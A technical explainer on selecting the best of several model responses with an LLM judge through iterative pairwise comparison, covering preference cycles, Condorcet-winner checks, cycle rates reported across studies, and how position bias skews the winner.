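A developer can't find preference cycles by searching the log of a finished run, because the log can't contain any. If each candidate is a point in a graph and each comparison is a line between two points, every new candidate adds one line, which connects it to a candidate already in the graph. A loop would require comparing two candidates that are both already in the graph, which the procedure never does. The graph is therefore a *tree*, meaning that all its points are connected and no lines form a loop.

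Suppose the log for three candidates shows that A beat B and then C beat A. These verdicts fit the ranking C, A, B, but they also fit a cycle in which B beats C. Only comparing B with C would show which is right. With more candidates, the log still always fits at least one ranking, however cyclic the judge's preferences are.

According to Miller, the log proves that the winner beat every candidate that entered after it and, unless it entered first, one candidate that entered before it. Every other candidate lost once. The log is therefore enough to prove the winner a Condorcet winner only if the winner took part in the first comparison.

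### Checking the winner

A developer can check whether the winner beats every other candidate by judging it against the candidates it hasn't been compared with. If the winner entered in position k, with k at least 2, there are k − 2 such candidates. The check takes no extra comparisons if the winner entered first or second, and L − 2 if it entered last, so picking the winner and checking it takes at most 2L − 3 comparisons in total.

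If the winner beats all the remaining candidates, it is a Condorcet winner. If it loses to any of them, no Condorcet winner exists, because the procedure would have returned one, so the check can stop at the first loss. In the jumper example, D has been compared only with A. B wins when compared with D, and the log already contains D's win over A and A's win over B, so this one extra comparison is enough to reveal the cycle.

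Other methods can do slightly better in the worst case. Dey (2016), in *Query Complexity of Tournament Solutions*, gives the minimum number of comparisons that guarantees finding a Condorcet winner, or establishing that none exists, as

$$2L - \lfloor \log_2 L \rfloor - 2$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. Dey credits this result to Balasubramanian and colleagues (1997) and notes that Procaccia (2008), in *A note on the query complexity of the Condorcet winner problem*, rediscovered it. Single elimination followed by a check reaches this minimum. A balanced bracket takes L − 1 comparisons, and its winner has already met at least ⌊log₂ L⌋ opponents, which leaves at most L − 1 − ⌊log₂ L⌋ to check.

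The averages below assume a random entry order and a Condorcet winner, which is then equally likely to enter in any position:

| Candidates | No check | With check, average | With check, worst case | Minimum for the worst case | Round-robin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2.3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 5.2 | 7 | 6 | 10 |
| 8 | 7 | 9.6 | 13 | 11 | 28 |
| 16 | 15 | 21.6 | 29 | 26 | 120 |

With three candidates, the check can require a full round-robin. With five, it increases comparisons by about 30% on average, but the total is still about half that of a round-robin.

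A developer can also reduce the number of comparisons the check needs by choosing the order in which candidates enter. If a reward model gives a rough idea of which candidates are best, the developer can enter those first. If one of the first two is a Condorcet winner, the ordinary run compares it with every other candidate, so the check needs no extra comparisons. But if the judge makes random errors, entering early is a disadvantage.

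### What to do when the check fails

If the check finds a cycle, the developer can drop the prompt, keep the winner anyway, or make more comparisons. Keeping the winner can make sense because a cycle may mean the candidates are about equally good. Agrawal and colleagues take this view in document ranking. They treat candidates in a cycle as tied and accept any of them as the best if the cycle is at the top. By that standard, iterative pairwise ranking always succeeds, because it always returns a member of the top cycle.

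This is reasonable when the judge's preferences form a cycle because it can't tell similar responses apart. It doesn't fit the jumper example, where all four responses belong to the top cycle but D is worse than C in every way. Agrawal and colleagues suggest breaking ties, if necessary, with a secondary signal such as the score from the search engine that first retrieved the documents. For model responses, a reward model could supply such a score.

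Another option is to count wins, as in Copeland's method. This can never choose D over C, since C beats everything that D beats and also beats D. In the jumper example, B and C have two wins each, while A and D have one each, so a secondary signal would only have to break the tie between B and C.

In the worst case, this method requires comparing every pair, as Dey proves. Suppose five candidates are arranged in a circle and each beats the next two, so all of them have two wins. If even one comparison is missing, its result could give one candidate three wins and another only one. So no algorithm can identify the candidates with the most wins until it has made all ten comparisons.

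A developer can limit the number of comparisons by running the round-robin only on prompts that fail the check and reusing the verdicts in the log. If 10% of 100,000 prompts with five candidates had no Condorcet winner, the whole process would take about 568,000 comparisons, compared with 400,000 without the check and a million for a round-robin on every prompt.

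## How often judges' preferences form cycles, and why

Published rates of inconsistency in LLM judges' preferences range from below 1% to above 80%, mostly because researchers counted different things. Some looked at triples of responses and others at larger sets. Some counted only cycles, while others also counted certain patterns of ties.

### Cycles and near-ties among three responses

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions with stored responses from many models. They took three models at a time and had a judge compare each pair of their responses to each instruction, recording the probability the judge gave to each response being better. They ran every comparison twice in each order and averaged the results. A response won if its average was above 0.525, lost if it was below 0.475, and tied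 otherwise.

The hard measure of non-transitivity is the percentage of instructions on which the three pairwise results are not transitive. Each of the three comparisons can end in a win, a loss or a tie, which gives 27 combinations, and 14 of these violate transitivity. Only two of the 14 are cycles. The other 12 each contain at least one tie, for example when A beats B but C ties with both.

Xu and colleagues also repeated the count without the tie band, so that any average above 0.5 is a win. Exact ties are then very rare, and nearly all the remaining violations are cycles:

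| The three models | GPT-4-Turbo, with tie band | GPT-4-Turbo, without | GPT-3.5-Turbo, with tie band | GPT-3.5-Turbo, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All far apart | 3.98% | 0.25% | 21.37% | 1.12% |
| Best far ahead, other two close | 5.96% | 1.24% | 22.48% | 0.25% |
| Top two close, third far behind | 3.98% | 0.99% | 22.86% | 1.86% |
| All close | 8.45% | 2.86% | 20.87% | 1.99% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo looks far less consistent than GPT-4-Turbo only when results near 0.5 count as ties. Its verdicts depend heavily on which response comes first, so averaging over both orders often gives a result near 0.5. Most of its violations therefore involve ties rather than cycles. Each judge's preferences formed cycles on at most 23 of the 805 instructions.

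This distinction matters for iterative pairwise ranking. Suppose again that a judge declares a tie when two responses differ in quality by less than t = 1, and that three responses have quality 7.0, 7.6 and 8.2. The middle one ties with both others, but the 8.2 beats the 7.0. This is a violation by the hard measure, but the procedure still returns a response within t of the best, which isn't guaranteed when the judge's preferences form a cycle.

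The hard measure also ignores the size of a violation. If A clearly beats B and B clearly beats C, it makes no difference whether A's chance of beating C is 0.45 or 0. Xu and colleagues therefore add a soft measure, which compares each observed probability with the one implied by the other two. It assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the log-odds of a win equal the difference between two scores. Log-odds then add up along a chain:

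$$\ln\frac{p_{AC}}{1-p_{AC}} = \ln\frac{p_{AB}}{1-p_{AB}} + \ln\frac{p_{BC}}{1-p_{BC}}$$

Here p_AB is the probability that A beats B. If A beats B and B beats C with probability 0.8 each, both odds are 4 to 1, so A should beat C at odds of 16 to 1, or with probability 0.94. Rearranging the equation gives predictions for the other two pairs. (The formula that Xu and colleagues print for these predictions has the wrong sign in the exponent, so anyone reusing it should derive it from the equation above.)

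The soft measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the observed and predicted probabilities, averaged over the three pairs. This divergence is the entropy of the average of two distributions minus the average of their entropies. It is 0 if they are identical and, with base-2 logarithms, at most 1. In the example, the results depend on A's chance against C as follows:

| Chance that A beats C | Hard measure, with tie band | Hard measure, without | Soft measure |
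|---|---|---|---|
| 0.94 | Transitive | Transitive | 0.00 |
| 0.60 | Transitive | Transitive | 0.19 |
| 0.51 | Not transitive | Transitive | 0.24 |
| 0.40 | Not transitive | Not transitive (cycle) | 0.32 |

The soft measure is positive in the second row even though the verdicts there rank the responses A, B, C. It thus includes departures from the Bradley–Terry model that don't affect the winner, which makes it less useful for predicting tournament failures.

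Cycles largely disappear when results are averaged over instructions. Xu and colleagues compared 20 models by their average win rates and found no cycles. This is reassuring for leaderboards, but averaging doesn't help a developer who selects responses, because they need a separate winner for every prompt.

### Rates for larger sets

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Voting with the Graph*, had judges compare all six pairs among four responses to each prompt. They define the *cycle incidence rate* as the percentage of prompts on which these verdicts contain at least one cycle. A tie counts as no preference, so it can't be part of a cycle. The prompts come from RewardBench 2, a test set for reward models and judges, and each has one chosen and three rejected responses.

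Guan and Du examined triples of candidates that a single model sampled for the same problem, with eight candidates per problem in their main experiments. They measured each single-aspect judge separately, so their cycle rates don't cover the majority votes that decide matches.

*Close and Sort* (Liu, Chen and Yan, 2026) reports a much higher rate, but its judges score each response separately instead of comparing pairs. Its unit is a *profile*, which combines one judge, seven systems of similar ability and five questions. On each question, the system with the higher score wins, and the system that wins more questions wins the pair. The scores on any one question give a consistent ranking, so a cycle can arise only from combining the five questions, just as it arises from combining voters' rankings in Condorcet's voting paradox.

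In *ELSPR*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) count responses instead of prompts. Their judge compares seven responses to each question, every pair in both orders, and a pair counts as a tie if the verdict changes with the order. Their rate is the share of all responses that belong to a group of three or more in which a chain of wins and ties leads from each response to every other, excluding groups in which every pair ties. The rate averaged 68.0% over five sets of questions for Qwen2.5-Max, and reached 83.4% on one of these sets for the weaker Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

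A single tie can put every response in one non-transitive group. Suppose a judge ranks seven responses consistently, except that its verdict on the best and the worst depends on which it sees first, so that pair counts as a tie. A chain of wins links the best response to the worst, and the tie links the worst back to the best. All seven responses then count as non-transitive, although 20 of the 21 pairs fit one ranking and there is no cycle of wins.

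| Source | Judge | What the rate counts | Responses or systems per set | Triples per set | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | Instructions with a cycle | 3 | 1 | 0.25–2.86% |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | Instructions with a cycle or inconsistent ties | 3 | 1 | 4.0–8.5% |
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | Prompts with a cycle | 4 | 4 | 5.0% |
| Liu and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Prompts with a cycle | 4 | 4 | 8.2% |
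| Guan and Du | Gemini-2.5-Flash, GPT-5-mini | Triples that are not transitive | 8 | 56 | 2.5–10.8% |
| *Close and Sort* | Ten judges | Profiles with a cycle | 7 | 35 | 34.7% |
| Yu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Max | Responses in a non-transitive group | 7 | 35 | 68.0% |

At the same rate per triple, a larger set is more likely to contain a cycle because it has more triples. A set of four has four triples, and without ties, one or two of them are cyclic if the set contains a cycle. GPT-5.2's rate of 5.0% of sets therefore corresponds to roughly 1.25% to 2.5% of triples, and DeepSeek-V3.2's 8.2% to roughly 2.05% to 4.1%. These figures are close to the rates for cycles alone in Xu and colleagues' data, so the two studies roughly agree when both rates are measured per triple.

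With eight candidates, the rate of non-transitive triples gives a much less precise estimate of how many problems contain a cycle. At Guan and Du's rates, a problem has an average of 1.4 to 6.0 non-transitive triples, some of which may involve abstentions rather than cycles. Eight candidates can form up to 20 cyclic triples, so an average of 1.4 could mean that 7% of problems have 20 each and the rest have none, or that most problems have one or two.

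High transitivity can even result from bias. In *Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking*, Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024) had models compare answers to multiple-choice questions two at a time. The models' transitivity scores were between 89% and 97%, compared with 59% for random choices. The researchers scored comparisons that showed the answers in their listed order separately from those that reversed it. A model that always picked the answer shown first would score 100%, because its choices would reproduce the order of the list.

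### Prompts without a Condorcet winner

A cycle can change the result of iterative pairwise ranking only on prompts that have no Condorcet winner. None of these rates measures the share of such prompts, but the cycle incidence rate gives an upper limit for sets of four. With GPT-5.2, at most 5.0% of Liu and colleagues' sets can lack a Condorcet winner because of a cycle.

The true share of sets without a Condorcet winner is lower if some cycles include only candidates that lose to the best one. Without ties, four candidates have 64 possible patterns of wins. A cycle appears in 40 of them, and 32 of those have no Condorcet winner. If every verdict were a coin flip, 80% of the sets with a cycle would lack a winner. That percentage is probably lower on RewardBench 2, where one response is better than the other three and many cycles may include only the rejected responses.

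The same data give an upper limit on how often cycles occur among five candidates, the number Chen and colleagues use by default. Five candidates contain five sets of four, and any cyclic triple belongs to two of them, so a group of five with a cycle has at least two cyclic sets of four. If 5.0% of all sets of four are cyclic, a group of five has 0.25 cyclic sets on average, so at most 12.5% of groups of five can contain a cycle. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the limit is 20.5%. Both limits assume no ties and responses about as varied as those in RewardBench 2.

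The earlier cost example assumed that 10% of prompts had no Condorcet winner. That looks too high for a judge like GPT-5.2, unless the candidates are more alike than the responses in RewardBench 2. The strongest models of late 2026 are newer than all the judges in the table and may produce fewer cycles.

Developers can measure how often their own prompts have no Condorcet winner by taking a random sample and checking whether each prompt's winner beats every other candidate. With five candidates per prompt, checking 1,000 prompts would take about 5,200 comparisons. If 5% of all prompts had no Condorcet winner, the estimate would be accurate to within about 1.4 percentage points.

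### Why similar responses produce more cycles

In Xu and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4-Turbo's preferences formed cycles more often when the three models it was judging were close in quality. Its cycle rate was 0.25% for models with win rates of 51%, 27% and 15% against AlpacaEval's baseline, and 2.86% for models with win rates of 27%, 26% and 22%. Xu and colleagues found the same pattern when they tested every set of three from their 20 models. GPT-3.5-Turbo did not show this pattern, probably because it struggled to tell the responses apart even when the models differed greatly.

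Random errors alone would produce this pattern. Suppose a judge's verdicts follow the Bradley–Terry model and the scores of three responses are evenly spaced:

| Chance that a response beats the next best | Chance that the best beats the worst | Chance of a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 73% | 88% | 12.7% |
| 88% | 98% | 2.8% |
| 95% | 99.8% | 0.4% |

Three equally good responses form a cycle a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible patterns of verdicts are cycles. The chance falls quickly as the gaps in quality widen, since a cycle then requires at least one unlikely verdict.

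Candidates from a single model are hard to rank because they come from the same distribution and so have the same expected quality. The many ties in Chen and colleagues' results suggest that their judge often couldn't separate such candidates. A cycle rate measured on responses from different models may therefore underestimate the rate among candidates from one model.

However, samples from one model can still differ greatly. For example, one solution to a mathematics problem may be correct and the next wrong. On the tasks with correct answers, the majority of Guan and Du's judges preferred the correct solution in 78% to 92% of comparisons between a correct and an incorrect one. Condolence letters written by one model may not differ so clearly.

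How much a cycle matters depends partly on what causes it. A cycle among almost equally good responses does little harm, unlike the one in the jumper example.

### Random errors or shifting criteria

Liu and colleagues treat cycles mainly as random measurement error. They assume that the responses have a true ranking and that each verdict has the same chance, above 50%, of matching it, independently of the other verdicts. Suppose the judge wrongly prefers the worst response, Z, to the best one, A. Any response M between them completes a cycle if the judge correctly prefers A to M and M to Z. A correct verdict is part of a cycle only if another verdict in that cycle is wrong, so verdicts that appear in many cycles are more likely to be errors.

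Simulations support this reasoning. With 8 to 12 responses, 85% of the verdicts that a simple algorithm flagged as inconsistent were errors, compared with 20% of all verdicts. But Liu and colleagues built random errors into the simulations, so the result can't show that such errors also cause real judges' cycles. They acknowledge that responses with different strengths can also produce genuine cycles.

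Their own measurements suggest that most of a judge's mistakes are not independent random errors. With one prompt, the judge Qwen3-32B was 85.7% accurate and had a cycle incidence rate of 6.7%. If each verdict were independently wrong 14.3% of the time, about 34% of sets of four would contain a cycle. Independent errors at a rate of only 2.3% would produce the observed 6.7%. Even if half of the judge's misses were ties, the expected cycle rate would still be more than twice the observed rate.

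Most of the wrong verdicts must therefore be consistent with one another. For example, a judge that always prefers the longer response makes many mistakes but never produces a cycle, because it ranks the responses by length. A low cycle rate is therefore only weak evidence that the judge picks good responses.

Xu and colleagues accept that position bias contributes to cycles but argue that it can't be the only cause. For the three close models, GPT-4-Turbo preferred the same response in both orders for all three pairs on 217 instructions, but its preferences still formed a cycle on one of those instructions. Xu and colleagues suggest that the judge's criteria can shift between comparisons when the responses are similar, as in rock-paper-scissors.

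A single instruction is weak evidence, but other prompts produced up to 10 such cases among 181 order-consistent instructions, which makes the finding more convincing. Xu and colleagues did not test whether the criteria had shifted. The other 22 cycles with the original prompt all included at least one pair whose verdict changed with the order of the responses. This does not prove that position bias caused them, because closely matched responses make both order effects and random errors more likely.

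Guan and Du's results also suggest that shifting criteria are only part of the explanation. Each of their judges compared solutions on a single aspect, yet 2.5% to 10.8% of triples were not transitive. Some aspects, such as general correctness, are broad enough that a judge's criteria could still shift. Even so, telling a judge which aspect to compare doesn't guarantee consistent preferences.

Judging the same triples repeatedly would help show whether cycles come from random errors or from stable criteria. If each verdict is independently wrong with probability e, a triple forms a cycle with probability e(1 − e), or 9% for e = 0.1. Taking the majority of five verdicts on each pair would reduce both the error rate and the cycle rate to about 0.9%. Cycles from stable criteria would remain no matter how many verdicts were taken.

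A mistake that the judge makes every time, such as overlooking the same bug in a program, could also produce cycles that recur when the comparisons are repeated. A researcher could try to separate this cause from changes in the judge's criterion by holding the criterion constant and checking the facts on which each verdict depends. Xu and colleagues ran each order twice, but those runs can't replace this test because the temperature was set to 0, which removes most of the randomness from the judge's output.

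Guan and Du report a related test that measures accuracy rather than cycles. On competition mathematics problems with candidates from GPT-5.2, a general-purpose judge selected a correct answer 66.7% of the time with one verdict per match and 69.3% with the majority of five verdicts. Five judges that each considered a different aspect reached 82.7%. Repeating the same question removed few of the errors, which suggests that the judge made many of them consistently.

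### Prompts and ties

Xu and colleagues tried six prompts with GPT-4-Turbo on the three close models. The checklists consist of yes-or-no questions that GPT-4-Turbo wrote for each instruction. The table shows the number of non-transitive instructions out of 805:

| Prompt | With tie band | Without tie band |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 68 | 23 |
| Verdict only, with checklist | 64 | 23 |
| Reasoning first | 153 | 47 |
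| Reasoning first, with checklist | 177 | 52 |
| Reasoning first, ties allowed | 144 | 92 |
| Reasoning first, with checklist, ties allowed | 193 | 139 |

The checklist helped only slightly when the judge gave just a verdict, and it did not reduce the number of violations when the tie band was not used. When the judge reasoned first, the checklist made its preferences less transitive. Xu and colleagues suggest that the checklist may conflict with the criteria the judge would otherwise use.

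Step-by-step reasoning more than doubled the number of violations, even though it reduced position bias. The number of instructions with order-consistent verdicts on all three pairs rose from 217 to 301. Violations may have increased because reasoning makes the judge's final probabilities more extreme. If the judge is almost certain of A in one order and almost certain of B in the other, the average is close to 0.5. The band treats this as a tie, but without it a tiny difference decides the winner.

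Xu and colleagues conclude that allowing ties increases non-transitivity, and Yu and colleagues report the same for their measure. The table supports this clearly only without the tie band. With the band and no checklist, allowing ties reduced violations from 153 to 144.

Liu and colleagues found fewer cycles with a prompt that encouraged ties. Two of their prompts for Qwen3-32B list the same criteria, but the first tells the judge to find a clear winner whenever possible, while the second tells it to choose a winner only when it is completely confident. The second prompt lowered the cycle incidence rate from 5.7% to 2.3%, but also lowered accuracy from 82.0% to 76.8%. Two other prompts that discouraged ties had cycle rates of 6.3% and 6.7% and accuracies of 84.2% and 85.7%. One of these was a few lines long and the other described five weighted criteria in detail, so detailed criteria did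 not prevent cycles here either.

The findings on ties are compatible because the studies count ties differently, so allowing ties can raise Xu and colleagues' violation rate while lowering Liu and colleagues' cycle rate. Suppose a judge ranks three responses in the order A, B, C when it has to pick a winner. If it may declare ties, it might call A and B equal, call B and C equal, and still prefer A to C. Xu and colleagues would count this as a new violation, while Liu and colleagues would find no cycle. If instead one verdict in a cycle of three becomes a tie, Liu and colleagues would no longer count a cycle, but Xu and colleagues would still count a violation.

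This may not explain the whole difference. Xu and colleagues tested ties only with prompts that asked for reasoning first, while Liu and colleagues asked for a verdict alone and used a different judge. For prompts that allow ties, Xu and colleagues also count cycles and inconsistent ties together.

The lower accuracy of the cautious prompt may partly reflect the scoring. Liu and colleagues say that accuracy excludes ties, but the algorithm they print divides the number of correct verdicts by all comparisons, so every tie counts as incorrect. If they used that algorithm, a judge that declared more ties would score lower even if it made no more wrong choices.

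A cautious prompt is reasonable for iterative pairwise ranking if the judge declares ties only between responses of similar quality. If the judge also declares a tie whenever each response has a different strength, the procedure may keep a poor current winner that a more decisive judge would have replaced.

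## When the verdict depends on which response is shown first

Many of the cycles in GPT-4-Turbo's preferences included a pair whose verdict changed when the responses swapped places. Iterative pairwise ranking usually shows each pair in only one order, so a developer would not notice such a change. If the judge strongly favours one position, the winner can depend more on the order of the responses than on their quality.

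### Measuring position bias

To measure position bias, a developer shows the judge each pair twice and swaps the order of the responses the second time. A judge that can't declare ties then picks the same response twice, the first position twice, or the second position twice.

Two statistics summarise the results. The *flip rate* is the share of pairs whose verdict changes with the order. The *first-position rate* is the share of all comparisons that the response shown first wins. If the judge picks the first position twice on a share f of the pairs and the second position twice on a share s, then

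$$\text{flip rate} = f + s, \qquad \text{first-position rate} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(f - s)$$

A symmetric judge has a first-position rate of exactly 50%, because each response is shown first once. But a judge can have a 50% rate without being symmetric. For example, if it picks the first position in both orders on 20% of pairs and the second position in both orders on another 20%, its rate can still be 50%, even though its verdict changes with the order on 40% of pairs.

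A high flip rate doesn't prove position bias either, because a judge that chooses at random between two similar responses changes its verdict half the time. Random flips split about evenly between the two positions, so a large gap between f and s is better evidence of bias.

If the candidates enter in random order, a developer can use logs of past runs to estimate how often the judge picks the response shown first. In each prompt's first comparison, both candidates are random samples, so a judge with no position bias would pick the first one half the time. With 1,000 prompts, the estimate is accurate to within about 3 percentage points. Later comparisons should be left out because the current winner has already beaten another candidate and should win more than half the time.

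### Position bias in recent judges

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that most judges favoured the response shown first, and only GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts in more than 60% of cases. Several newer judges favour the second response instead.

Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, had three judges compare pairs of news summaries in both orders, with the temperature set to 0. The judges answered with a single letter for the first summary, the second summary or a tie. The table shows how many pairs received different verdicts in the two orders:

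| Judge | Pairs whose verdict changed | First position both times | Second position both times | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 142 | 38 | 68 | 36 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 329 | 27 | 273 | 29 |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 908 | 1 | 794 | 113 |

Zhang and colleagues give percentages only of the pairs whose verdict changed with the order, which makes two of the judges look alike. Of those pairs, GPT-4o-mini chose whichever response came second both times on 83%, and Claude-Haiku-4.5 on 87%. If this comparison used all 1,000 pairs from the main experiments, GPT-4o-mini did so on 27% of all pairs and Claude-Haiku-4.5 on 79%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so on only 7%.

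These judges gave no reasoning before their verdicts. Asking for reasoning made GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts more consistent when the order of the responses was swapped, so the same models might show less bias with a prompt that asks for reasoning.

Guan and Du measured the first-position rate of their single-aspect judges before correcting for order:

| Task | Gemini-2.5-Flash judging Gemini-3.1-Pro | GPT-5-mini judging GPT-5.2 | GPT-5-mini judging Qwen3-8B |
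|---|---|---|---|
| AIME mathematics | 43% | 32% | 47% |
| HMMT mathematics | 49% | 35% | 68% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 48% | 33% | 54% |
| Valid chess moves | 49% | 35% | 46% |
| Best chess moves | 44% | 36% | 46% |

GPT-5-mini picked the first of two GPT-5.2 solutions only 32% to 36% of the time. If every verdict named a winner, then by the formula above it must have picked the second position in both orders on at least 28% to 36% of pairs.

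That assumption matters because the judges could also answer "no preference", and Guan and Du don't say how they counted such answers. They treat 50% as neutral, which suggests they excluded the "no preference" answers. If they instead counted them as not choosing the first solution, a judge with no position bias that abstained 30% of the time would also have a rate of 35%.

The direction of a judge's position bias can depend on which model wrote the responses. On the same HMMT problems, GPT-5-mini favoured the second of two GPT-5.2 solutions but the first of two Qwen3-8B solutions. A developer therefore needs to measure position bias on the kind of candidates the judge will compare.

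All of these judges are small or inexpensive models, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026. But developers may well choose an inexpensive judge for a large training set.

An average over all pairs can also understate the bias among similar candidates. In three of their four groups of models, Xu and colleagues found that verdicts were most consistent between orders for the two models furthest apart in quality. If half of the pairs have a clear winner that the judge picks in both orders, the judge picks the first response 50% of the time on those pairs. An overall rate of 35% then means that it picks the first response only 20% of the time on the other half.

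### Five equally good candidates

Suppose five candidates are equally good, the judge never declares a tie, and the current winner always comes first in the prompt. Let q be the probability that the judge picks the current winner. The first candidate has to survive four comparisons, so it wins with probability q⁴. A later candidate k has to displace the current winner once and then survive the remaining 5 − k comparisons, so it wins with probability

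$$(1 - q)\,q^{\,5-k}$$

| Entry position | q = 0.35 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% | 6.25% | 24% |
| 2 | 2.8% | 6.25% | 10% |
| 3 | 8.0% | 12.5% | 15% |
| 4 | 23% | 25% | 21% |
| 5 | 65% | 50% | 30% |

Even a judge without position bias picks the last candidate half the time, because that candidate needs to win only once. A judge that favours the second position raises that share to 65% when q = 0.35. A judge that favours the first position lowers it, but also gives the first candidate an advantage.

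Stronger biases leave the earlier candidates almost no chance of winning. Zhang and colleagues fit a statistical model to their judges' verdicts. Leaving out ties, its estimates imply that q for two equally good summaries would be about 0.45 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 0.24 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.01 for Claude-Haiku-4.5. With these values, the last of five equal candidates would win 55%, 76% and 99% of the time, respectively. The estimates are rough. In a test on synthetic data, the method estimated a judge's bias as 1.40 when the true value was 2.0.

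Ties would weaken the effect when the judge favours newcomers, because the current winner stays after a tie.

### Wasted comparisons and favoured sources

If the five candidates are random samples from one model, it makes no difference which of several equally good ones wins. Position bias does harm when one candidate is better, because the judge can then pick a worse one based on the order in which they are shown.

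Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, describe this trade-off by adding an order term to the Bradley–Terry model:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = s_1 - s_2 + b$$

Here p is the probability that the judge picks the response shown first, s₁ and s₂ are the scores of the responses shown first and second, and b is the judge's position bias, which is positive if it favours the first position and negative if it favours the second. When the responses are equally good, the scores cancel and p equals q, so q = 0.35 corresponds to b ≈ −0.62.

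Suppose one of five candidates is better than the other four, which are equally good, and a judge without position bias would prefer it in 80% of comparisons. The candidates enter in random order, and the current winner is always shown first. Without bias, the best candidate is the final winner 55% of the time. This falls to 48% with q = 0.35 and to 21% with q = 0.01, close to the 20% expected from choosing at random.

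A mild bias towards the current winner helps because it has usually beaten another candidate already and is therefore more likely than the newcomer to be the best. With q = 0.7, the best candidate wins 57% of the time. Chen and Frazier's Winner Stays gives the current winner a similar advantage. But if the bias is too strong, the first candidate hardly ever loses. With q = 0.9, the best candidate wins only 42% of the time.

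If the candidates come from different models in a fixed order, the bias also favours one of the models. With five equally good models and q = 0.35, the last model would win on about 65,000 of 100,000 prompts and the first on about 1,500. Without position bias, the numbers would still be 50,000 and 6,250, so the fixed order causes much of the imbalance.

Shuffling the candidates before each run gives equally good models the same 20% chance of winning, whatever the value of q, but comparisons whose verdicts depend on position are still wasted.

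A dataset can present responses in a fixed order even if nobody intended to favour a source. Cai and colleagues note that PandaLM, a collection of human judgements on model responses, originally displayed the responses in a one-sided order. If an LLM judge sees each pair only in that order, its position bias could look like a difference between models.

### How position bias creates cycles

Suppose three responses have quality 7.0, 7.8 and 8.6, and the judge adds a bonus of 1 to whichever response comes second:

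| Shown first | Shown second | Second response with bonus | Judge prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.6 | 7.8 | 8.8 | 7.8 |
| 7.8 | 7.0 | 8.0 | 7.0 |
| 7.0 | 8.6 | 9.6 | 8.6 |

These verdicts form a cycle even though the judge detects every difference in quality. The bonus reverses the two closer comparisons, but the best response beats the worst in either order.

If responses enter iterative pairwise ranking from best to worst and the current winner is shown first, the procedure makes only the first two comparisons and returns the worst response. The losses add up as they do under a tie rule that favours the newer response.

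Position bias doesn't always produce cycles. Suppose a judge always picks the second of two responses. If a developer shows every pair from responses A, B and C in alphabetical order, the result is a transitive ranking, with C above B and B above A. If the developer randomizes the order of each pair, each verdict is equally likely to go either way, and the three responses form a cycle a quarter of the time.

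To test the link in real verdicts, Xu and colleagues measured how much the judge's probability of preferring a response changed when that response switched positions. They added up the changes for the three pairs in each set of three responses, which gives a total between 0 and 3. Across all sets of three from their 20 models, GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were more often non-transitive when this total was higher.

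Similarity between the responses may explain part of this relationship. Some cycles also occurred when the verdict was the same in both orders, so removing position bias would probably reduce the number of cycles but not eliminate them.

### Choosing where the current winner appears

Randomizing the order of the two responses in every comparison requires no extra calls to the judge and prevents a consistent advantage for either the current winner or the new response. However, it turns the bias into noise, because the random order now decides close comparisons.

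A developer who knows which position the judge favours can instead put the current winner there. In the example with the bonus of 1, a newcomer then replaces the winner only if it is better by more than 1. By the same argument as for ties, the returned response is always within 1 of the best, however many candidates there are. The loss could approach L − 1 if the current winner were in the other position.

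The table compares these options in the earlier example, where one of five candidates is better and would win 80% of comparisons without bias. Here q is the chance that the judge picks the first of two equally good responses, and the last two rows use two calls per comparison. The percentages are the best candidate's chance of winning overall:

| Procedure | Calls | q = 0.01 | q = 0.35 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.7 |
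|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current winner first | 4 | 21% | 48% | 55% | 57% |
| Current winner second | 4 | 23% | 58% | 55% | 44% |
| Random placement | 4 | 21% | 52% | 55% | 50% |
| Both orders, coin flip if they disagree | 8 | 21% | 52% | 55% | 50% |
| Both orders, current winner stays if they disagree | 8 | 23% | 63% | 65% | 61% |

When the position bias is moderate, putting the current winner in the favoured position works better than random placement and takes the same number of judge calls. But this requires knowing which position the judge favours, and GPT-5-mini favoured different positions when judging GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-8B solutions. Putting the winner in the other position by mistake works worse than random placement. The method also gives early candidates an advantage, so the candidates should still enter in random order.

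### Judging both orders

Judging each compared pair in both orders takes 2(L − 1) calls for L candidates, or eight calls for five candidates. The two calls for a pair can run at the same time, so this doubles the compute but not necessarily the waiting time. The developer also needs a rule for pairs on which the two verdicts disagree.

The main text of Guan and Du's paper describes picking one of the two responses at random when the two orders produce different winners. For a judge that always names a winner, this has no advantage over a single call in a random order. Suppose a response wins with probability a when it is shown first and c when it is shown second. If it wins in both orders, it is picked, and if it wins in only one, it has a 50% chance of being picked. Its overall chance is therefore (a + c)/2, even if the two verdicts are correlated. A single call in a random order gives the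 same probability.

A second call with the responses in reverse order helps only if the developer acts on disagreements between the two verdicts. In iterative pairwise ranking, treating a disagreement as a tie keeps the current winner, which raises the best candidate's chance of being selected from 52% to 63% when q = 0.35. This calculation assumes that the judge's errors in the two orders are independent. The second call helps less if the judge misses the same mistake both times.

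In a panel of judges, a judge whose verdict depends on the order of the responses can abstain, which avoids adding a random vote. An appendix to Guan and Du's paper describes discarding such verdicts, which contradicts the main text, where a coin flip decides them.

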